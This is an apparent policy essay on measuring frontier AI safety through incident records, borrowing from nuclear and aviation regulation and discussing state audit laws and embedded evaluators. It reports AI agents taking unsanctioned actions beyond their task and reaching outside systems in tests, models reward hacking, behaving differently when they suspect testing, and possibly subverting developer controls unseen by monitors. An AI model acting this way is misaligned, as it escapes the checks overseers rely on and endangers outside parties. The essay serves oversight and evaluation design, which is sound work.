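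Testers can repeat a test of an AI model, but nobody can repeat a reactor's operating history. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, testers would need about 550 independent runs before a change and 550 after it. That is nine times as many runs as AISI made in this exercise, but a far smaller task than collecting 245,000 reactor-years from each of two fleets. To keep the runs independent, testers would have to clear away everything one agent left behind before starting the next.

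AI researchers could run the same model with and without a particular safeguard, randomly assigning runs to each group. Nuclear researchers could not do this and had to rely on natural experiments. Such a test could show, for example, that restricting a model's internet connection prevents unauthorised actions. To show that a rule requiring this restriction works, a government would also need evidence that developers obey the rule and would not have restricted the connection without it.

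Some organisations already run the same tests on different developers' models. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The reported rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is unlikely to be noise, but the test used only 25 scenarios, so the ranking could change with different ones.

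AISI's 8% comes from tests in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions, so the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The rate may be more relevant to developers' own research, where agents can also have broad access and weak safeguards.

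Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. An agent that believes a website is part of a simulation may attack it without intending to affect anyone, while one that suspects a test may behave unusually well. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed was mixed, so it is unknown whether the incidents overstate or understate how often agents would misbehave outside tests.

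Each new model may behave differently from the last. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, but OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra by December. If the new model had a lower incident rate, the cause could be a new rule, better training or a change in how well it recognises tests. Testing an old model alongside the new one would reveal changes in the test itself, but it would not separate the effect of a new rule from that of better training.

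### The missing accident model

The main objection to treating these events as precursors is that no accepted model connects them to a catastrophe. When a reactor loses outside power, NRC analysts know which other systems must fail before the core melts, and they have failure data for many of them. For the malicious code in AISI's test, an analyst would have to estimate the chances that a reviewer accepts it, that it then spreads widely, and that someone or something uses it to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has good data on the last two steps. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

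Reactor models are also manageable because they assume that components don't search for ways around safeguards, but an AI agent pursuing a task may try one route after another until it finds a gap. A safeguard that stops 99% of random errors could therefore stop far fewer deliberate attempts. A calculated conditional probability of catastrophe would imply knowledge that nobody has, as did the FAA's guess that 99 in 100 crews would recover from the 737 MAX fault.

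Regulators can still classify incidents without calculating that probability. They could use ordinal severity classes, which rank events without measuring how much worse one is than another, or count the safeguards that were lost. The federal guide already advises developers to use severity scoring, and AISI assessed each unsanctioned action for its potential to cause harm. But the guide is voluntary, so developers don't have to use the same scale.

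Ordinal classes can support some firm conclusions. In the invented example below, a government introduces a rule, and the figures are incidents per 1,000 test runs.

| Severity class | Before the rule | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a control stops the agent | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2: the agent reaches an outside system but does no damage | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 3: the agent damages an outside system | 2 | 1 | 4 |

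In case A, incidents have become rarer in every class, so the record has improved whatever the weights. In case B, whether the record has improved depends on the weights. If the classes score 1, 2 and 3 points, the total falls from 66 to 48. If they score 1, 10 and 100, it rises from 340 to 500. The second set may be closer to reality, since two events accounted for most of the total risk from a decade of American reactor precursors. Case B therefore still requires an accident model to set the weights.

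Counting lost safeguards has a similar weakness. In AISI's worst case, the developers' filters, tight network limits and live monitoring were absent, while the human reviewer and a later security alert worked. That makes three of five safeguards lost, but an analyst could change the fraction by dividing network security into several parts. The count also treats a filter that testers switched off the same as one that an agent defeated, although only the defeated filter is evidence of what the agent can overcome.

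Data on minor AI incidents are worth collecting because if agents reach outside systems less often under the same test conditions, people outside the companies are better protected. But a fall in minor incidents cannot show that a catastrophe has become less likely. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had green safety ratings while its reactor lid was corroding.

Researchers could partly test the connection by checking whether developers with more incidents in the lower classes later have more in the higher ones. They would need several years of records that identify each developer. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025).

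## Audits and comparisons of frontier AI rules

No accepted model connects minor AI incidents to catastrophes, so governments may have to judge developers partly by how well they manage risk. In nuclear power and aviation, outsiders assess operators' risk management through industry bodies, resident inspectors and audits. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in outside evaluators. Researchers have about a year to record how developers perform before the audits start.

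### An industry body for AI developers

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons from industry-led safety bodies in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. They argue that similar bodies could use AI developers' expertise to reduce AI risks without burdening the developers excessively. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

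Expertise alone is probably not enough. Lévêque argues that peer pressure worked at INPO, the American nuclear operators' body, because shared accident costs, an insurer and the NRC reinforced it. AI developers meet few of these conditions. An accident at one developer does some damage to the others, because the public and politicians may turn against the whole industry. But the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 creates no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies promised only to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

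Rivalry between AI developers is another obstacle. When INPO began, most American reactors belonged to regulated utilities, which lost little by showing their plants to engineers from other companies. But an engineer from a rival AI developer could learn very valuable training methods. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they can spread good practice between companies only if their contracts let them share what they learn.

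AI regulators could also review one another, as nuclear regulators do through the IAEA. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, so their officials could compare how each state handles incident reports. Japan's experience before Fukushima suggests that, before the first review starts, they should agree to hold a follow-up visit and publish the results.

### Supervisors inside the company

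The NRC's resident inspectors are one model for continuous supervision, in which a regulator assigns permanent staff to each company. These supervisors can demand documents, attend meetings and question employees whenever they see a reason to. The US Federal Reserve has a similar system for banks, and in 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning teams of that size to six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people.

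The main argument for continuous supervision is speed. A developer can train a model and use it internally for months between annual audits, and the agents in the 2026 incidents caused trouble during testing. A company can also learn to satisfy a fixed checklist, but supervisors can ask questions it has not prepared for.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust and boric acid without realising that the reactor lid was corroding. AI supervisors would have even less to guide them, because their field has no agreed measure like core damage frequency. They might also come to see risks as the company does, which is why France did not post resident inspectors at its plants. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating its supervisors and having a separate team re-examine a random sample of their work.

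Illinois has adopted a much weaker form of regular oversight. Under the version of its law that the state senate passed, large developers must write a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send it to a state agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The agency keeps these summaries confidential.

### Safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers make a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. A safety case argues from evidence that a particular use of a system is safe enough. It has four parts:

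- the objectives, which define "safe enough"
- the arguments that the system meets them
- the evidence for those arguments
- the scope, or the conditions under which the case holds.

The developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and the company's board or a regulator decides. All of them assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Unlike a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for managing risk, a safety case must also explain why following the policy makes a particular system safe.

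Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. Their sample argument is that the system lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm. By the rule of three, confirming that limit from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event. The safety case would therefore rest almost entirely on argument and testing.

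Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Safety cases are most useful for forcing a company to write down its assumptions before anything goes wrong. If Boeing had needed to defend its assumption that pilots would react quickly, a reviewer might have asked to see the simulator test in which a pilot reacted slowly.

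By November 2026, OpenAI was describing outside assessments as a complement to its own safety cases, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will test four such claims at OpenAI:

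1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose evaluators examine 100,000 internal sessions and find no attempt at subversion. If monitors catch every attempt, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 33,000 sessions. If they catch one in five, the limit rises to about 1 in 6,700. Evaluators cannot set a reliable limit without knowing what share of attempts the monitors miss.

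### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a computing threshold must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They call Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers. However, NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York required a single audit when a developer first qualified.

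Auditors will report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and explain any deviations. One of the law's main requirements is that developers publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily, just as the 737 MAX complied with the FAA's rules.

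The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the senate's version, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. Developers may require auditors to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so outsiders can at least see whether the auditor examined test records or relied on interviews.

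TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply addresses whether enough auditors exist, but not the lack of common standards. If two auditors ask different questions, readers can't tell whether the company with the better report is safer. ICAO reduces this problem by using the same list of questions for every country, and Illinois could publish one for AI developers.

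The law's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. A bad audit report may hurt a developer more by damaging its reputation, so publication is an important part of the law.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

Under the White House accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. None of these commitments involves publishing anything. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter qualifications, but her description is accurate.

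The government has not filled that gap. Its Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the opportunities and risks of AI within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by about the beginning of February 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For one of these, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tries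 to tell readers where its conclusions depend on information they can't see, which is useful, although readers still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

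| Arrangement | What an evaluator could learn | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Whether a developer follows the law and its own framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | Whether a company's internal controls work | No commitment to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | How risky the company's models and practices are | METR's risk assessments |
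| METR at OpenAI | What OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in one large training run | OpenAI promises reports on this phase of assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good | Findings for the public as well as the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

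OpenAI's programme offers less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

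The limits on interviews matter because documents rarely contain what staff are afraid to write down. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than no disclosure, but they discourage employees from raising problems that leave no written trace.

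A dispute that autumn may have further discouraged employees from speaking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Evaluators should record how many employees approach them over time, since a fall could mean that staff have fewer concerns or that they are more afraid to speak.

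### One policy in every state

A natural experiment comparing Illinois, the state that requires annual audits, with California could miss the audits' effect, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a single governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. If the Illinois audits lead OpenAI to improve a safeguard, Californians will benefit too, so the improvement will not appear as a difference between the two states.

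Foreign developers aren't a useful comparison group, because the laws also apply to them if people in those states can use their models. Smaller developers are exempt from the audits, but their models may be less capable and pose different risks.

Researchers can still compare the laws as institutions by scoring each one on its regulator's independence, competence, openness and power, the criteria Lévêque used for nuclear regulators. They should do this before a disaster, so that nobody can choose the criteria to fit the outcome. However, if every developer follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, even a good set of scores could not predict which state's residents will be safer.

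Under a single policy, researchers can still make one comparison, between the same developers before and after the audits begin. They will need reliable records from before January 2028 to do so.

### Four records to start in 2027

An outside body should start collecting four kinds of data from every large developer by early 2027, using the same definitions throughout:

| Record | How to collect it | What could distort it |
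|---|---|---|
| Results of repeatable tests | Run a fixed, secret set of tests on each new model, and rerun them on archived models | Models may recognise the tests |
| Incidents and exposure | Count incidents per 1,000 agent runs, separating runs with internet access from the rest | Better monitoring finds more incidents |
| Time to correct faults | Count the days from discovery until an outsider confirms the repair | Companies may repair the easy faults first |
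| Staff given to safety | Count full-time equivalents on fixed dates, and the computing power they receive | Companies may relabel existing jobs |

The tests and incident rates come closest to measuring safety. Correction times show whether a company acts on what it learns, as the FAA and the Army failed to do with the close encounters near Washington. Staff numbers are the weakest measure, because a company can employ many safety researchers and ignore them. They are still worth tracking, since a sudden staff cut could explain a later change in the other three measures.

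Correction times need care because some faults will still be open when the data end. Suppose a developer finds ten faults and repairs six of them after 4, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 20 days, while four remain open after 90 days. The average for the repaired faults is about 11 days. The median for all ten is 17 days, because the open faults will each take longer than any of the repaired ones. If researchers counted only the repairs, a developer that left its hardest faults open would look quick.

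Public records will not be enough, so researchers need an agreement with the developers to keep identifiable records, even if outsiders see them only later. It is unclear whether Illinois will collect incident reports in 2027. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the senate's version gives no separate starting date for the reporting duty, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates the duty from January 2028. The state's first annual report is due in January 2029 and will combine and anonymise the incidents.

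Researchers should record when each developer first let in outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026, so 2027 cannot serve as an audit-free baseline for them. If evaluators have already helped them correct their worst faults, a comparison that starts in 2027 will understate what audits can achieve.

### What six developers can show

Suppose six developers provide these records, and incident rates in the fixed tests fall at all six after the audits begin. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of six falls would be 1 in 64. That would be fair evidence of an improvement across the industry, but it would not show that audits caused it. Every large developer becomes subject to audits at about the same time, and better training methods could spread through the industry in the same year.

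A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later will provide a slightly better test. Its audits start 90 days after it qualifies, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare how it changes with how companies already being audited change. But if one of six companies is newly audited, it has a 1 in 6 chance of showing the largest improvement even if audits have no effect.

Critics may also object that models change within months, so an audit may be published after the developer has replaced the system it describes. This is a serious problem for an audit of one model. It is less serious for the Illinois audits, which examine a company's procedures, because a company may approve and monitor models the same way through several releases.

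Rapid change also gives researchers more to observe, because a developer may release several models a year. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the laws' computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If tests of each new model gave independent evidence about audits, researchers could soon have a large sample.

The evidence is not independent, however, because one company's models share its staff, methods and faults. A simple formula for the standard error of the average change across six developers is

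√((D² + M²/m) / 6)

D is how much the true change varies between developers, M is how much the measured change varies between models from the same developer, and m is the number of models tested from each developer in each period. The table uses invented values of 3 percentage points for D and 4 for M. It gives the 95% margin of error, which is 2.57 standard errors for a sample of six.

| Models per developer in each period | Margin of error for the average change |
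|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.2 points |
| 4 | ±3.8 points |
| Unlimited | ±3.1 points |

If the average share of test runs with an incident fell from 8% to 4%, testing one model per developer would not reliably detect the change, and testing four would give a borderline result. Even testing an unlimited number of models would leave a large margin of error, because there would still be only six developers. Supporters of fast change are right that it produces more data, but those data are more useful for assessing individual developers than for estimating the effect of a law.

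### Randomising part of the audit

Illinois could get much better evidence by varying the audits within each company. Each year, the state and the developer could list ten safeguards, such as the filter on an agent's internet access or the procedure for shutting down a misbehaving model. The state would choose five at random for a detailed examination, in addition to the audit the law requires. A year later, a different team would test all ten without knowing which five the auditors had examined.

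With six developers, the study would have 30 examined safeguards and 30 unexamined ones. If half the unexamined safeguards failed the later test, the failure rate among the examined ones would have to be about 18% or lower for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After three years, with 90 safeguards in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%. These figures treat safeguards as independent, so the real study would probably need longer.

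Because each company would have safeguards in both groups, a new model, a lawsuit or a change in federal policy would usually affect both in similar ways. The comparison would still work if a company applied one policy in every state. Its main weakness is that auditing one safeguard may prompt the company to improve the other nine, which would make the audit look less useful than it was. The study would also measure only whether audits improve safeguards, and someone would still have to judge whether those safeguards could prevent a catastrophe.

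### Auditors who depend on the developers

Developers may choose lenient auditors or reward those who produce favourable reports. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

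The Illinois senate's version of the bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Donations can also fund evaluations. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even an independently funded evaluator needs the developer to grant it access, and may soften its criticism to keep that access.

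A state could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors itself from a list of qualified firms. To measure how thorough an auditor is, officials could work with the developer to plant 20 realistic faults, such as a missing approval or an unreported incident, in the records and test systems the auditor will examine. If the auditor reported 14 of them, its detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. Faults that the auditor found but withheld to please its client would count as missed.

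If officials planted faults to test an auditor, the developer would have to hide the plan from the staff who deal with the auditor, and officials would have to remove the faults afterwards. An auditor that suspected a test might work harder. This would be a benefit if officials planted faults every year without announcing when, but auditors could still miss dangers that nobody had thought to plant.
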